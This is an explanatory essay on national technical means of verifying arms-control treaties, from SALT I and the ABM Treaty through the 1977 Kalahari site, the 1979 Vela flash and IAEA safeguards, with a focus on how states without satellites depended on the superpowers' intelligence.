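# National technical means of verification and the states that lack them

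## What are national technical means, and how did they become an accepted way to verify treaties?

National technical means of verification (NTM) are the satellites, radars, listening stations, seismic networks and other instruments that a state uses to check other states' compliance with an agreement without entering their territory. The term entered treaty law in May 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze for five years the number of launchers for those missiles. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side used equipment it already owned to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's equipment.

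### The basic terms

Monitoring means collecting and analysing data on what a state is doing. Verification means judging, from those data and any other evidence, whether the state is keeping its agreement. In the American government of the 1970s, different offices did the two jobs. Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA officer who represented the United States on the commission for SALT disputes from 1973 to 1976, said in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that intelligence agencies reported what the Soviets were doing, and policy officials decided whether it amounted to a violation and how to respond. Patton and Podvig, in *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), also treat political judgment as a central part of verification. They point out that the same facts can lead to an accusation or to a settlement by consultation, depending on relations between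 the two governments.

Treaties often combine remote observation with other methods of verification. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a place on a state's territory. This needs the host's cooperation, but inspectors can look inside a building or under a missile's nose cone, which a satellite cannot do. In a data exchange, a state reports its own holdings, and the other parties can then check the figures. An international monitoring system is a set of sensors that an organisation runs for all parties to a treaty, all of whom may receive the data. The best-known example is the network of seismic stations under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Such a system may use the same model of seismometer as a national technical means, but a national technical means belongs to one government, which receives the data.

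Diplomats customarily called remote observation "non-intrusive". *Verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), questions this usage by comparing the observed state to a householder whose neighbours photograph his property from the air, monitor his telephone and post, question his departing visitors and follow his bank account. By the diplomats' definition, none of this is intrusive because the neighbours never enter his property.

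### What each kind of instrument can establish

States built almost none of this equipment for arms control. According to SIPRI's *The technology of verification*, the instruments of verification are exactly the same as those of military and political intelligence. *Arms Control Pacts Can Be Verified*, a Cold War press article, describes some of the American equipment: hydrophones cabled along the ocean floor, camera satellites, radars around the Soviet perimeter, ships covered in antennas, seismic arrays, and listening posts in Turkey, Pakistan and China. Such systems run whether or not a treaty exists. Patton and Podvig note that states watch each other constantly, within the limits of the equipment they own. Russia suspended New START, the last US–Russian treaty on strategic arms, in 2023, and the treaty later expired. Inspections and data exchange ended, but the satellites remained in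 orbit.

Photographic satellites were the main means of verifying SALT. A typical one at the time orbited about 200 kilometres above the ground, passing close to the poles as the Earth turned beneath it, so it could photograph nearly any area within several days. The detail in its pictures depends first on their scale, the ratio of image size to object size, which equals the camera's focal length divided by its height. SIPRI calculated this for the mirror of the American Space Telescope, as a stand-in for the classified cameras. With a focal length of 57.6 metres at a height of 200 kilometres, one millimetre of film covers about 3.5 metres of ground. The best military film reportedly separated 900 lines per millimetre, which gives a theoretical resolution of 4 millimetres, enough to read a car's number plate.

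No satellite achieves that. Vibration, air turbulence and diffraction (the spreading of light that enters a mirror of limited width) all blur the picture. By the standard optical formula, diffraction alone limits the resolution of a 2.4-metre mirror to roughly 5 centimetres from that height. High magnification also narrows the view. At the Space Telescope's focal length, a strip of film 23 centimetres wide covers only 800 metres of ground, so analysts need a reason to point the camera at a particular place. Photographs do reliably show the number, position and outer dimensions of large objects in the open. The standard example is the silo of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which the Interim Agreement limited. A photograph of a closed silo does not show whether a missile is inside, or how many warheads it carries.

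Ordinary cameras can't photograph the ground through cloud or in darkness. Imaging radar supplies its own illumination and works in both conditions, but its images are harder to interpret, and in 1985 SIPRI still counted it among the technologies well short of their potential. Radar suits large metal objects with distinctive outlines, such as a submarine at its pier in the Arctic winter. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union no more than 62 modern ballistic-missile submarines. Radar can detect a submarine's hull but can't show the state of the missiles inside.

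Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications, radar emissions or missile-test signals. For arms control, the most valuable signals were telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its makers during a test. Analysts can use telemetry to estimate throw-weight, roughly the payload a missile can deliver, which photographs cannot show. SALT II, the 1979 successor agreement, forbade changing an existing ICBM's throw-weight by more than 5 per cent, but SIPRI estimated that existing techniques might detect a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. The testing state can also easily withhold telemetry by encrypting it, transmitting it in a narrow beam at low power, or recording it on a tape aboard the missile and recovering the tape afterwards.

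Seismic stations detect underground explosions and give their time, place and strength. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Estimating yield from ground motion requires knowledge of the local rock, so the treaty included an exchange of geological data. A small nuclear blast can also resemble a chemical one. For explosions in the atmosphere, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 outlawed, satellites look for the flash and aircraft collect radioactive debris. Debris can prove that an explosion was nuclear, but a well-contained underground test may release none. A flash by itself proves little, so analysts compare it with weather, seismic and radiological records before calling it a test.

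### Why the first agreements relied on looking from outside

Graybeal said American officials learned from the 1958 Surprise Attack Conference that Soviet leaders regarded secrecy as a military asset. Moscow had already turned down President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal for mutual aerial photography, and in 1960 it shot down an American U-2 aircraft that was photographing its missile sites. The Soviets also rejected a freeze on strategic delivery vehicles that Washington proposed in 1964, objecting to the extensive on-site inspections it required. Graybeal thought they also refused because the Soviet Union was behind at the time, and neither side liked to negotiate from weakness.

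By 1961, American satellites could pick out missile silos across large areas of the Soviet Union. Moscow at first protested that orbital photography broke international law, just as the U-2 flights had. American lawyers compared outer space to the high seas, open to everyone, while Soviet lawyers described the space above their country as its airspace. The Soviet Union dropped the objection in 1963 and never explained why. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of the study, gives as the most likely reason that Soviet officials had come to see how useful their own satellites would be for watching the United States and other countries. American silence probably made the change easier. The Kennedy administration had banned official talk of the satellites in 1961, and no president publicly admitted that they photographed Soviet territory until Jimmy Carter did in 1978.

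Around 1966, by Graybeal's account, American planners shifted their focus from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because satellites could monitor launchers more easily. A silo takes a long time to dig and cannot be moved, while a missile can be hidden in a shed. This choice made an agreement possible without inspectors, but the Interim Agreement capped launchers without limiting the number of warheads on each missile. Graybeal credited improvements in monitoring with making both SALT agreements possible. He also told the senators that a key question about SALT II was whether monitoring had improved enough to verify its terms.

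### Article XII of the ABM Treaty

Article XII of the ABM Treaty turned tacit toleration of national technical means into a written rule, and Article V of the Interim Agreement contains matching language. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of explicitly accepting these means and banning interference with them.

Paragraph 1, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, commits each party to use the national technical means "at its disposal" in a manner consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". This condition separates permitted observation from espionage. A satellite in orbit meets it, but a spy plane in another state's airspace does not. The boundary between those cases is unclear because no SALT agreement defines national technical means. American negotiators did not want to reveal their more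 sensitive systems, and feared that an incomplete list would leave the omitted ones unprotected. SIPRI reports that Americans usually explain Soviet reticence as a refusal to legitimise US listening posts in third countries. Because the paragraph covers only means already at a party's disposal, it gives no state any new ability to monitor others, which mattered little between the two superpowers but a good deal to everyone else.

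Under the non-interference rule in paragraph 2, neither party may interfere with the other's national technical means so long as they operate in accordance with paragraph 1. The rule prohibits destroying or blinding a satellite, but not developing a weapon that could do so. In 1975 American analysts investigated suspicions that the Soviets had blinded US satellites with something like a laser, and traced the glare to large fires along broken gas pipelines. The parties had also promised not to build very large phased-array radars, which could become the main component of a missile defence. As the State Department explained in its analysis of the treaty, a related agreed statement exempted radars used to track objects in space or as national technical means. The United States built one on Shemya Island in Alaska, and in 1975 Soviet officials asked whether it was really an ABM radar.

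Paragraph 3 bans "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", so concealment breaks the rule only if it is intentional and interferes with verification. A second sentence exempts existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, so neither side had to move indoor work into the open. Graybeal approved of the loose wording because a precise list would have encouraged the Soviets to design around it. A list of telemetry channels they must not hide would also have revealed which channels the Americans depended on.

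Both sides tested the clause. From 1973 the United States covered some of its Minuteman missile silos during modernisation work with prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres, several times larger than the earlier ones. The Soviets objected that the shelters, which Washington described as protection from the weather, were concealment. The United States cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. In early 1977 the Soviets placed a large net over a test silo. They denied that the agreement applied to it, but later removed it. Disputes over telemetry were harder to settle. SALT II permitted encryption except where it impeded verification, but the two sides had no agreed way to tell when it did. By 1984 President Reagan was accusing the Soviet Union of violating that understanding.

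The ABM Treaty ended when the United States withdrew in June 2002. By then, other agreements, including the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and SALT II, had adopted its provision for verification by national technical means.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

Countries bound by a rule against concealment need a forum where they can raise suspicions. American negotiators had proposed one for compliance questions in the second week of the first SALT talks, according to a paper in the Ford Library, and Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created it as the Standing Consultative Commission. It opened in Geneva in the spring of 1973 and met at least twice a year. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wished. The delegations worked out procedures for dismantling weapons, exchanged notifications, and considered both alleged breaches and what the treaty calls "situations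 which may be considered ambiguous". The commission had no judge and could not overrule either delegation if they disagreed.

Before the United States raised a doubtful finding in Geneva, intelligence agencies compared what they had observed with the text of the agreements, an interagency group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, and the President decided whether to proceed. Officials also discussed how to raise the question without exposing the sources and methods behind the intelligence. Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that he knew of no case in which the need for secrecy had stopped the United States from raising and defending a complaint.

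His example was the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. In 1973 and 1974 American observers concluded that the radar had apparently been tracking ballistic missiles during tests. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", to prevent either side from turning its anti-aircraft network into a missile defence. The tracking could have been innocent, since test ranges need precise tracking and the treaty did not limit radars used for that purpose. When the United States raised the question, the Soviets denied any ABM testing and pointed to the exemption for range instruments. The activity stopped a short time later, so the Americans no longer had anything to object to, although nobody had established its purpose.

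By 1979 the United States had raised eight issues in the commission and the Soviet Union at least five, according to Graybeal's list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* includes an official summary in which the American complaints were resolved either because the Soviet activity ceased or because further information removed the concern. That is one party's account of its own diplomacy, and much of the supporting detail became public while the Carter administration was seeking Senate approval for SALT II. The commission met in private, and neither commissioner could publish its proceedings without the other's consent, although Graybeal insisted that this gave neither of them a veto over his government. Privacy let the delegations clear up ambiguities before the press declared a violation, but it also meant that other countries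 learned only what the two governments chose to release.

### From a count of silos to a judgment

The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting construction of additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, so each side's ceiling was the number it had built or under construction on that date. Compliance seems simple to check, since new photographs should show the same number of silos as old ones.

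In 1973 the United States found additional silos of a different design under construction at a number of Soviet launch sites. The contemporary press report *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* says the discovery presumably came from satellite photographs. The monitoring had correctly detected new silos, but whether they broke the agreement depended on what would go into them, which photographs of the construction could not show. When the United States raised the matter, the Soviets replied that the silos were hardened launch-control facilities, bunkers for the crews who would fire the missiles. American officials discussed this answer through 1975 and 1976 as more intelligence came in, and concluded that the silos did serve launch control. They closed the question in early 1977 but reserved the right to reopen it.

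That took more than three years because any monitoring system produces false alarms, events that look like violations but have an innocent cause. Analysts can reduce their number by ignoring weaker signs, but then they risk missing a real breach. If Washington had treated the first photographs as proof, it would have accused the Soviets of cheating because of a set of bunkers, but if it had ignored them, it might have missed new missiles.

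The Soviet Union also had to dismantle missile silos. It could have up to 950 launchers on submarines, but those beyond the first 740 could enter service only as replacements for older launchers, which it then had to dismantle by agreed steps and deadlines. By early 1976 it was required to dismantle 51 older launchers and was behind schedule on 41. The Soviets admitted this before the Americans could raise it, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to send no more submarines with replacement launchers on sea trials until they had. They kept both promises. American analysts kept noticing small departures from the procedures at some sites, and officials pursued them where they thought it necessary. But the officials judged that the Soviets had met the essential requirement, because the silos could not launch missiles and nobody could restore them quickly. Graybeal thought that even this was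 too much attention. He told the senators that checking every last detail of an almost completely dismantled silo used up intelligence resources needed for more pressing work.

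## What could the superpowers check that other states could not?

Only the United States and the Soviet Union owned the full range of equipment described above, but many Cold War arms control treaties had dozens of other parties. To check a treaty for itself, a government must be able to collect data, for example by photographing a suspected test site. It also needs specialists to interpret the data, who know what a test site looks like from above. Finally, it must be able to act on a finding effectively, by pressing the suspected state directly or persuading others to do so. The superpowers could do all three. Smaller states, meaning here those without their own reconnaissance satellites or worldwide signals intelligence, might have a seismic station or a good radiation laboratory, but they could seldom get from a first suspicion to a diplomatic result without a superpower's help.

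### Equal treaty rights, unequal equipment

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which covers the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, had 112 signatories by the end of 1984, by SIPRI's count. Only the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, had more. The test ban contains no explicit provision for verification. Its negotiators assumed that parties would use national technical means. The treaty gave every signatory the same legal position, but the vast majority had no such means. SIPRI observed that most states with reason to fear a rival's bomb had little or no way of detecting that rival's tests.

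The Sea-Bed Treaty of 1971 bans weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor, gives every party the right to observe what others do there, and lets a party with suspicions consult and cooperate with other parties. However, only the two superpowers had the technology to reach the ocean floor and monitor activity there. A smaller state that suspected one of them would have had to ask the other for help. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* quotes a 1982 article by the legal scholar I. I. Dore, who concluded that consultation would in effect mean a less-developed country siding with one superpower against the other. Such a country could pursue a complaint only if its chosen superpower also wanted to, and everyone else would see the complaint as a Cold War move.

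The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires parties to open their stations on the Moon to one another on a basis of reciprocity. SIPRI remarked that this put the United States and Mauritius on an equal footing, which seemed to mock equality more than promote it. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons from Earth orbit, but it gives no right to inspect objects there. Governments thus accepted inspection on the Moon, where there was little to inspect, but not in orbit, where both superpowers had satellites of real military value.

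### Interpreting the evidence and acting on it

A superpower could have shared its photographs, but they would have been of limited use to a government without trained interpreters. SIPRI estimated that interpreting satellite photographs took hundreds, possibly thousands, of trained people. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy thought that when the president saw pictures of Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962, the experts' conviction persuaded him more than the look of the photographs did. Kennedy might have doubted the story, Bundy thought, if he had not learned to trust those experts. In 1984 American officials showed journalists infra-red and low-light films that supposedly recorded arms shipments from Nicaragua to rebels in El Salvador. One journalist could make out only white blots and relied on the commentary to know what they were. A foreign government given a picture and its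 owner's explanation is in much the same position.

The explanation may also reflect what the owner wants to believe, or wants others to believe. SIPRI repeats the journalist Seymour Hersh's account of the SALT I negotiations, when Henry Kissinger was President Nixon's national security adviser. In that account, a former member of Kissinger's staff had to project how many missile submarines the Soviet Union could build, and understood that he was supposed to make the Soviet proposals fall in the middle of the range. Another agency in Washington with access to the same intelligence had some chance of noticing such an adjustment, but a foreign government that saw only the finished estimate had almost none.

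Acting on a finding was even harder. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets any party complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each held a veto. As SIPRI read the text, the complaining state must already have enough evidence to prove guilt, and the convention does not provide for independent investigation of a reasonable suspicion. States that lacked the means to collect evidence therefore had trouble even starting a case. Sweden and Japan proposed more ideas on verification than either superpower did, but SIPRI saw little they could do about a full nuclear test ban until Washington and Moscow agreed on one. It concluded that smaller states had no effective political means of pressuring the main nuclear powers.

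### What smaller states objected to

Treaties gave all their parties a legal right to check compliance, but only a few had the technology to do so. Other states complained about this, but much of their resentment was broader and concerned the weapons themselves. The Swedish disarmament negotiator Alva Myrdal wrote in 1974 that the superpowers were dominating the world through their arms race while negotiating insincerely about ending it. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam objected in 1983 that arms control, as the great powers practised it, would make their dominance permanent.

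Two Egyptian authors, M. Abdel-Hady and A. Sadek, listed three consequences for developing states in a 1982 SIPRI volume. These states could not control military reconnaissance of their territory, which threatened their interests and security. A satellite's owner might give other countries strategic information about a developing state without that state's approval. International law was also coming to accept that a state could use space for reconnaissance on its own authority.

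The superpowers watched each other on equal terms under the ABM Treaty. A country such as Egypt was within view of both superpowers' satellites but had none of its own, and it had no agreement with them on how they could use the pictures. Soviet photographic satellites did follow crises and wars in all parts of the world. In 1977, a group of equatorial countries made a related complaint about the Outer Space Treaty. They refused to regard it as the final word on the use of space because developing countries had lacked adequate scientific advice when others drafted it.

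American officials knew about the imbalance. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, worried that other nations "could create great difficulties" if they had to admit how many of their closely guarded secrets were not secret. Silence about satellites spared many governments embarrassment but kept their citizens from learning how much foreigners could see.

Some states took part in verification by lending their territory. Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, along with Australia, Japan, China, Cuba and others, allowed one of the superpowers to use air bases, electronic listening posts or communications links on their soil. In return a host might receive economic concessions, military aid or protection, but it had no right to the information collected there. The owner of the equipment decided what to share. SIPRI called this one of the least discussed and potentially most controversial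 issues in arms control.

Countries that hosted listening posts also ran a risk that the satellites' owners did not. The Soviet Union refused to recognise listening posts in third countries, so it could argue that the non-interference rule did not cover them. An American antenna in Turkey therefore had less clear legal protection than an American satellite over Soviet territory.

### The Kalahari test site, 1977

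Britain had nuclear weapons and received much American intelligence, but it learned of a suspected South African nuclear test site from the Soviet Union. On 8 August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan, about the site, at Vastrap in South Africa's part of the Kalahari Desert. A Soviet satellite had found it about a week earlier. According to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, the South Africans had drilled two 750-foot shafts there for underground explosions. The Americans apparently had similar pictures but had not told Britain, their closest ally.

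Brezhnev also sent a message to Washington. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, holds a draft of the American reply. In it, the United States asks for the site's coordinates, size, configuration and exact nature so that it can form "an independent judgment" of the likelihood of a test. If American satellites had already photographed Vastrap, this request suggests that nobody had recognised what was in the pictures, although it may also have been an attempt to find out how much the Soviets knew. Either way, a state with satellites could still miss a site until somebody told it where to look.

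Once the Americans had a location, they could check Brezhnev's claim themselves, even though he had not named his sources. No smaller state could have done the same. Papers Past's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a press report of 30 August 1977, describes how American photographs established within a few days that South Africa had built a testing tower and other structures needed for a nuclear detonation.

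The two governments could also act on what they found. In the State Department message *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the French foreign minister that American technical intelligence confirmed that the facility existed. He argued that the United States and France bore an urgent responsibility because they were South Africa's two most important suppliers of nuclear equipment and materials. *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023), a summary of British government papers, mentions a stormy meeting at which South African officials denied the allegations, a possible visit to the site by an American technical team, and British plans for a parallel protest.

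On 23 August President Carter publicly called on South Africa to accept international safeguards and stop trying to develop an explosive device, according to the Wilson Center's *Telegram from South African Embassy in the US* (1977). In October, the South African prime minister assured Carter that his government had not developed a nuclear explosive device and did not intend to.

In this case the arrangement worked about as well as it could for smaller states. Two rivals, each with good reason to expose a false claim by the other, examined the same piece of desert and agreed about it. Both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and one of them had influence over South Africa as a supplier. Even so, the timing raised suspicion, and British officials considered why the Soviets had brought up the matter just before an international conference in Lagos. A government without satellites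 had no pictures of its own to check whether the allegation was true, whatever the accuser's motives.

SIPRI named Angola, Zimbabwe and Mozambique as the states with the most reason to worry about a South African test, although Zimbabwe did not become independent until 1980. None of them could detect the preparations. They also had no treaty procedure to invoke, because the Partial Test Ban Treaty does not prohibit underground tests and South Africa had not joined the NPT.

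### The flash of 22 September 1979

Two years later the evidence came from a single American satellite, and the Americans could not agree on what it meant. The United States had designed its Vela satellites to detect nuclear tests. An atmospheric nuclear explosion gives off two flashes in quick succession, because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball, and each Vela carried light sensors called bhangmeters to record them. On the night of 22 September 1979, Vela 6911 recorded a double flash. It came from somewhere in a 3,000-mile area that included the South Atlantic and the Indian Ocean, according to the National Security Archive (2006). A nuclear test there would have been of a kind that the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits, unlike one in the shafts at Vastrap.

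Most of what outsiders now know about the American response comes from declassified papers. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) includes many of them, taken from the files of Gerard Smith, who had led the American team in SALT I and was by then a senior official for non-proliferation. In October 1979 a CIA-sponsored panel of three scientists found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, with a yield of 1.5 to 2 kilotons. They also noted a weakness in the data, which was that the readings of the second flash from the satellite's two bhangmeters were less consistent than usual. One of the three, the physicist Richard Garwin, wrote about a week later that he would bet two to one on a nuclear explosion, and suggested that a larger group look for combinations of natural events that could produce the same readings.

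The White House then appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and asked them to consider only the technical question. There were reasons to doubt that the signal came from a nuclear test. Vela 6911 was ten years old and more than two years past its design lifetime. Aircraft had collected no radioactive debris, and seismic records provided no evidence of an explosion. In 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion and might have come from sunlight reflected off a small meteoroid or piece of space debris passing near the satellite. Garwin, a panel member, signed the report, but exactly why he changed his mind is not publicly known.

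Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the report a whitewash. He relied on underwater sound recordings that the Naval Research Laboratory had only recently analysed. Ruina's panel had not had full access to them. Varona said the recordings contained signals unique to nuclear explosions at sea, and that the signals came from shallow water between two South African islands in the sub-Antarctic Indian Ocean. He also argued that a small explosion near the surface in that region might not have left debris that aircraft could find.

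The Carter administration had strong reasons to prefer a natural explanation. South Africa and Israel were the main suspects. Proof against Israel would have raised the question of sanctions six months after Carter had brokered its peace treaty with Egypt, and proof against South Africa would have complicated talks about Rhodesia and Namibia. Burr and Cohen argue that these difficulties would disappear if respected outside scientists found a non-nuclear cause. The panel's conclusion could still be correct, since its members could point to an ageing satellite and inconsistent sensors. But the government holding the data also had an interest in the answer, and other governments could not check whether that interest had influenced it.

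### Who learned of the flash, and when

The United States told Britain about the detection within days, and then prepared to tell France and West Germany. It was more careful with Australia. Before explaining what the satellite had detected, officials planned to ask whether Australian seismic stations had been switched on at the time. The White House then decided to inform the Australian government at the most senior level, and otherwise to use a cover story for the US Air Force's activities from Australian territory. The Americans decided which Australians would know what the equipment was doing, even though Australia was a close ally and hosted some of it.

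The Soviet Union heard nothing officially until the story leaked to the press on 25 October. The lack of notice surprised the American ambassador in Moscow, because the two governments had consulted each other about the Kalahari site. Vance explained that the first information had been highly inconclusive and that allies feared for the Rhodesia talks. Smith later asked a Soviet atomic energy official whether Moscow had any data that could help. The official said his own agency had none, and Smith's aide noticed that he did not say the same of his government.

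The papers that Burr and Cohen describe do not show Washington telling any of South Africa's African neighbours before the leak. Smith warned that disclosure could lead African states to press for broader sanctions against South Africa. He still wanted to consult Congress, allies and South Africa before the news broke, and he thought that failing to respond would make it harder to restrain Pakistan and India. Sixteen documents in his files were still classified in 2016, so the record may yet show other contacts.

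Smaller states could collect some evidence of their own. In November 1979 New Zealand's Institute of Nuclear Sciences reported short-lived radioactive substances in rainwater collected between 1 August and 28 October. This might have been the missing debris. Within days the institute's director had doubts, and an American officer from the Air Force unit that monitors foreign nuclear activity visited New Zealand and judged the evidence flimsy. On 23 November the director announced that new measurements did not confirm the result and that the original samples had been contaminated. The Americans had learned about New Zealand's rainwater in some detail but kept the Vela data secret.

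Another possible trace came from Australian sheep. The thyroid gland accumulates iodine, including iodine-131, a short-lived product of nuclear fission. Laboratory tests found abnormally high levels of iodine-131 in the thyroids of sheep that had grazed where rain fell on 26 and 27 September 1979 and were slaughtered near Melbourne that October. A professor at the University of Tennessee regularly received such glands from Australia and New Zealand for a monitoring programme. The result reached White House intelligence staff only in December 1980, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still had to rule out an industrial or pharmaceutical source. The sample came from a smaller state, but the known analysis and follow-up were American.

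Even Britain's access to American information had limits. In February 1980 the US embassy in London could not give British officials a US telegram about South African naval activities because its distribution was restricted, so it had to ask Washington for a version it could share. The American ambassador in South Africa complained that the press had fuller information about the flash than his government had sent him.

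### What later evidence adds

The case for a nuclear test has grown stronger since 1980, but nobody has proved it. Burr and Cohen side with those who think a test took place, and cite work by a Los Alamos scientist suggesting that the satellite's sensors worked correctly. A 2017 study by Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer drew on declassified papers and on modern research into interplanetary dust and high-speed impacts, which is relevant to the meteoroid explanation. *The Vela Incident*, a Space.com article, counts the study among recent assessments that support a detonation of some kind, but leaves the question open. In *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr report on a 2019 conference attended by many of the American officials involved, and write that US agencies never reached a consensus on the cause.

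An interagency memorandum of December 1979, available from the Wilson Center, discusses possible secret tests by South Africa, Israel, India and Pakistan, among other explanations. But the National Security Council had asked the agencies to assume that the flash was a nuclear detonation, so the memorandum adds nothing to the evidence that there was a test. It is also uncertain who would have conducted one. In October 1979 Smith told members of Congress that the government had no evidence against either Israel or South Africa. By February 1980 Carter wrote in his diary of a growing belief among American scientists that Israel had conducted a test.

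SIPRI argued in 1985 that if an internationally controlled satellite had recorded the flash, every interested state could have analysed the data and drawn its own conclusion. Specialists with access to the secret data disagreed about what it meant, so publication alone would probably not have settled whether there had been a test. But scientists outside the American government could have examined the bhangmeter readings while air, water and animal samples were still fresh, and other states would have had less reason to suspect that Washington had chosen the convenient answer. A state without its own specialists would still have needed outside help, but it could have asked Swedish or Indian scientists as well as American ones.

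### Does a treaty need to be verifiable by everyone?

A defender of national technical means can reply that much of this complaint does not apply to the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, which limited only the United States and the Soviet Union. Only those two could lose directly if the other cheated. They needed to be able to verify compliance, and they could. Angola had promised nothing under these agreements and had no obvious claim to the satellite pictures. It still benefited, because a nuclear war between the superpowers would have harmed countries far beyond their borders, and SIPRI judged that satellites on both sides helped to stabilise the competition between them. Sharing the pictures widely would also have weakened a deterrent to cheating, because a state has to be more careful when it does not know exactly what others can see. SIPRI accepted that some secrecy was useful for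 this reason.

Other states also benefited from the superpowers' rivalry. Each superpower wanted to expose the other's violations, so a smaller state could take some comfort when neither complained. Their silence is reassuring only if both can observe the event and at least one wants to talk about it. The Kalahari site met both conditions. The only public satellite recording of the 1979 flash is American, and the American government had reasons to keep quiet.

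The reply is still good for bilateral agreements, though it leaves out the host states, which accepted a risk for the sake of verification but gained no right to the results. It is much weaker for multilateral treaties. Each signatory of the Partial Test Ban Treaty gave up its right to test in the atmosphere in exchange for the same promise from the others. If one of them set off a bomb in September 1979, it broke its promise to every other signatory, not only to the United States. Article IV also allows a party to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government that cannot tell whether a test has taken place must rely on someone else when deciding whether to withdraw.

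Relying on a superpower matters more because its interests often differ from those of the state that depends on it. A possible two-kiloton explosion in a distant ocean posed no direct military danger to the United States, but confirming it would have caused serious diplomatic difficulty. A country bordering South Africa faced more danger from a hidden weapons programme and had less to lose by exposing it. In January 1980, after the Ruina panel's first conclusions, Vance told the American embassy in South Africa that Washington would try again for a nuclear settlement with Pretoria. By September, State Department officials were asking in a memorandum how far such talks could go before Africans suspected the United States of using a treaty to cover up South Africa's nuclear development. American officials recognised the distrust but had no shared evidence to counter it.

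It is harder to say how much the inequality held treaties back. More than a hundred states signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty although most of them could not verify it, so they evidently thought it worth having. Fear of fallout may have been reason enough. But SIPRI reported that a number of states refused to join the NPT, saying that it treated countries unequally, in particular by requiring International Atomic Energy Agency inspections only for those without nuclear weapons. SIPRI described this as "ostensibly" their reason, since a government that wants to keep the option of building a bomb can also complain about unfairness.

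SIPRI expected the problem to grow, because efforts to control arms would eventually have to involve all states, not only the strongest. It argued that no agreement, however many states signed it, could be truly international as long as a handful of countries controlled the monitoring technology. France responded to the imbalance by proposing an international agency with its own satellites, and Sweden led work on a seismic network whose data all participating states could use.

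## How far do international agencies depend on great-power intelligence?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gives smaller states one source of evidence that does not belong to a superpower. It sends inspectors into nuclear plants to measure material and take samples. The NPT requires these inspections, called safeguards, of parties without nuclear weapons. A government that cannot photograph a foreign reactor can at least learn what the agency has concluded about it. But inspectors mostly visit places that the inspected state has declared. For hints about other places, the agency has often relied on governments with large intelligence services, above all the United States.

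### Why inspectors can miss a secret plant

Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, describe how the IAEA and its members built safeguards around each state's own declarations. A state reports its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the report. Their basic method is a form of bookkeeping. The book inventory is the amount that should be in a plant according to the records of what has entered and left, and the physical inventory is what inspectors actually measure:

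material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

If a state's records show 100 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors measure 92, 8 kilograms are missing, an amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. But plutonium from an undeclared reactor is in neither figure, so comparing them would not reveal it.

The IAEA can set numerical targets for detection at declared plants. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the time within which inspectors aim to detect a sudden diversion: one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for less dangerous material. The target probability of detection is 90, 50 or 20 per cent, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. The document covers undeclared plants only in general terms, because nobody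 can calculate the chance of finding a building without knowing whether it exists.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme elsewhere. Time's *Bomb Brigades* described this as the agency's failure to spot Saddam Hussein's nuclear effort. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, said that an agency relying only on what officials in Baghdad told it would have become a "paper tiger". Kirchner and Oeter (2016), in *Technical Limits of Verification and Their Implications for Treaty Design*, similarly conclude that a state can manipulate routine inspections to hide weapons work. They want a safety net of measures that rely less on the state's cooperation, such as inspections at short notice, but inspectors still need to know where to go.

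### What the agency may use

Under Article VIII of the IAEA Statute, members should give the agency whatever information they judge would be helpful. After Iraq, members argued about whether the agency should accept information obtained by spying.

Maslov and Ustinov (2020) recount this argument in *IAEA Verification Activities*. Both were Russian diplomats in Vienna, writing in a personal capacity, and they are wary of using intelligence in safeguards. In December 1991 Blix proposed that the agency examine information from any source, including what members had collected through "national means". He accepted that a government might have ulterior motives for supplying it, but thought ignoring it would be a bigger mistake. Two specialists reporting directly to him would assess the material, and the agency could first ask the suspected state for an explanation.

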